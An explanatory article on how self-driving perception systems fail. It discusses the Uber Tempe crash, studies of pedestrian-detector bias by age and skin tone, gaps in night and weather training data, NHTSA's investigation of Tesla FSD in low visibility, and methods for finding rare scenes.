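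After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed, to allow for people crossing away from crosswalks, and to brake without the one-second delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the September 2018 version labelled the woman a pedestrian at 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and braked in time. Because several parts of the software had changed together, the result does not show how much of the improvement came from better recognition. Uber also ran the simulation itself, and its engineers already knew the crash in detail.

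### Do detectors miss some pedestrians more often?

Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, tested four general object detectors and four pedestrian detectors on 8,311 images from four sets of driving pictures. On average, the share of people the detectors missed was 20.14 percentage points higher for children than for adults. The gap between men and women was 1.19 points, and the gap between people with lighter and darker skin was 0.44.

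Children are shorter than adults, so they take up fewer pixels at the same distance. Li and colleagues limited this problem by labelling only people who were at least 50 pixels tall and had little or nothing in front of them, but the children could still be smaller in the pictures than the adults. A 1.1-metre child beside a 1.7-metre adult, for example, would be about 65 pixels tall if the adult were 100 pixels tall. Comparing children with more distant adults of the same height in pixels would separate the effect of size from other causes, such as a lack of children in the training data.

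An earlier study, *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019), found a larger gap by skin tone, but only under a strict measure. It used pictures from BDD100K, a set of street scenes from New York and the San Francisco Bay Area. The researchers divided people into lighter and darker skin types, as in *Gender Shades*, and left out anyone who appeared too small in the picture to judge.

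They measured average precision, which combines how many people a detector finds with how many of its boxes are right. Whether a box is right depends on its overlap with the true box:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area covered by both boxes}}{\text{area covered by either box}}$$

The looser standard requires an overlap of 0.5 and the stricter one 0.75. A box of the right size can be off to one side by up to a third of its width under the looser standard and up to a seventh under the stricter one.

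| Test pictures | Strict, lighter skin | Strict, darker skin | Loose, lighter skin | Loose, darker skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, average of eight detectors | 67.1% | 55.9% | 92.0% | 91.4% |
| Without partly hidden people, average of eight | 74.6% | 62.1% | 94.9% | 94.8% |
| Day, one detector | 63.9% | 58.4% | 91.8% | 91.0% |
| Night, one detector | 41.7% | 53.2% | 81.4% | 91.7% |

The detectors did about equally well on both groups under the looser standard, so the 11.2-point gap under the stricter standard mostly reflects less precise boxes rather than missed people. The gap of only 0.44 points in the later study is consistent with this, but the two results may not be fully independent. Both studies include 3,513 skin-tone labels from BDD100K, so the later one probably reused the earlier labels.

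The strict gap was slightly larger when partly hidden people were left out, so they do not explain it. Darkness does not explain it either, because the gap also appeared in daytime pictures. Chance is harder to rule out. The test pictures contained only 100 people with darker skin, and Wilson and colleagues estimate that a score for this group could be off by up to 17 points. All eight detectors had a gap, but they were all tested on the same 100 people. Confirming a gap of 5 points would take about 4,000 people with darker skin and 12,000 with lighter skin.

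Some test sets cannot measure this gap. Li and colleagues did not label skin tone in their three sets of European street pictures because the pictures showed so few people with darker skin.

### Giving rare pedestrians more weight

The BDD100K training pictures had 2,724 labelled people with lighter skin and 789 with darker skin. To test whether this imbalance caused the gap, Wilson and colleagues multiplied the loss for people with darker skin by different weights. They trained each version ten times and averaged the results under the strict standard:

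| Weight on darker skin | Lighter skin | Darker skin | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.8% | 53.5% | 6.3 points |
| 2 | 60.8% | 55.7% | 5.1 |
| 3 | 63.4% | 58.3% | 5.1 |
| 10 | 62.1% | 56.3% | 5.8 |

Tripling the weight improved the score for people with darker skin by 4.8 points and for people with lighter skin by 3.6. The gap therefore shrank by only 1.2 points, less than the 2 or 3 points by which scores varied between training runs. The imbalance may still matter, because reweighting cannot add the variety that more pictures would.

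### Night and weather in the data

In the results by time of day, darkness made a larger difference than skin tone. For people with lighter skin, the detector's strict score was 22 points lower at night than in daytime, and its loose score was 10 points lower. At night, the detector scored higher on people with darker skin than on people with lighter skin, but the night results included only 15 people with darker skin.

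Some driving datasets contain few or no pictures taken at night. Of the 456 labelled people in this comparison, 84 appeared at night. CityPersons, one of the datasets in the later study, contains only daytime pictures, so a detector could score well on it and still fail in the dark. Li and colleagues found that detectors missed women more often than men at night. Detectors tended to perform better in brighter scenes, with smaller gaps between groups.

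BDD100K also includes dusk, rain and snow, so training on it might be expected to improve detection in its own test pictures. Wilson and colleagues compared the same type of detector trained on BDD100K and on MS COCO, a collection of pictures with 80 kinds of object:

| Training pictures | Strict standard | Loose standard |
|---|---|---|
| MS COCO | 16.0% | 56.9% |
| BDD100K | 18.8% | 45.4% |

These scores are lower than those above because they include small and distant people. Training on the street scenes raised the strict score by 2.8 points but lowered the loose score by 11.5. Part of the difference may come from the labels. In BDD100K, the box around a person often includes an umbrella or suitcase, while MS COCO labels these objects separately.

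The comparison therefore does not clearly support the idea that adding pictures of bad conditions solves the problem, but it is not a fair test because the cameras, places and labelling rules changed along with the light and weather. A better experiment would keep the number of street pictures fixed, replace some daytime pictures with pictures taken at night or in fog, and test on new pictures of both kinds.

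New training pictures also help only if the camera still captures enough of an object to recognise it. A network could learn to recognise a car in thin fog, but not in a picture where glare has turned the car and everything around it white.

### Glare and dust in front of Tesla's cameras

A US investigation concerns this kind of failure in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver assistance system that steers and brakes while the driver remains responsible. Tesla began phasing out radar in 2021, and FSD now relies only on cameras. Because cameras can lose sight of the road, separate software is supposed to detect when their view is too poor and warn the driver.

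The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, opened the investigation in October 2024 and upgraded it to an engineering analysis, a more advanced stage, in March 2026. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, such as glare or airborne dust, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's records include further crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

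The document attributes the crashes to perception problems, but it does not establish a final cause or mention gaps in the training data. The system allegedly fails to notice poor visibility and warn the driver in time. This resembles the overconfidence of classifiers on kinds of objects missing from their training data, because the system keeps operating without a useful warning when its output is less reliable.

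The investigation was still open in July. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July, NHTSA asked Tesla for the greatest distances at which FSD can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. These figures could show how quickly recognition worsens as visibility falls. Deciding whether more training pictures would help also requires looking at the camera images. If a person can still see the vehicle ahead in them, better training might be enough; otherwise, the car needs a better camera or another sensor.

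NHTSA also asks about an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to how Tesla understood the limits of a camera-only system. The title alone does not show that radar would have prevented any of the nine crashes.

Tesla has since updated the software that detects poor visibility. According to its own analysis, the update might have affected, though not necessarily prevented, three of the nine crashes. In March, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had introduced the update or which cars had it. Tesla has also said that a different way of processing camera data, "direct photon counting", eliminates the effect of glare. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports that the engineering analysis covers 3,203,754 vehicles and that this stage often comes just before a recall.

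### How developers look for rare scenes

Developers search recordings from their cars for unusual scenes so that they can find gaps in their training data before a crash happens. Uber's operators used a tablet to tag unusual events outside the car or strange behaviour by the software, and the company regularly reviewed video from the cameras. A program could also search the records for signs of trouble, such as an object whose label keeps changing. People can then label the scenes it finds and add them to the training set.

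Rare scenes take a lot of work to find, even with a good search program. Suppose a scene occurs in one of every 10,000 drives, and the program finds every case but wrongly flags 1% of the other drives. In 50,000 drives, it would find five real examples among about 500 false alarms, and someone would have to check them all.

The search also depends on good records. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes involving FSD. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. A company that has trouble finding crashes in its own data may well overlook many near misses in fog or glare, which leave fewer traces.

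Simulation lets developers vary a rare scene without waiting for it to happen again. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the Tempe crash with different walking speeds and crossing angles. Its standard emergency braking, which Uber had switched off, avoided the woman in 17 of them and slowed the car to less than 10 mph in the other three. But Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the simulation tested the timing and strength of the braking, not whether the car would recognise a woman with a bicycle at night.

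Thatcham Research, a British organisation, instead tested a real car on a closed track. A standard 2017 XC90 drove at the speed of the car in Tempe towards a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle across the road. The NTSB reports that the XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. This is independent evidence that a car already on sale, with real sensors rather than ideal ones, could respond to the scene.

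The track test does not show that searching fleet recordings or training on simulated scenes improves recognition, because it did not compare the same software before and after such training. An outside tester could make that comparison using rare scenes the developer had not seen. The test would need many kinds of scene, since software adjusted to recognise a woman pushing a bicycle might still fail to recognise someone pushing a wheelchair.
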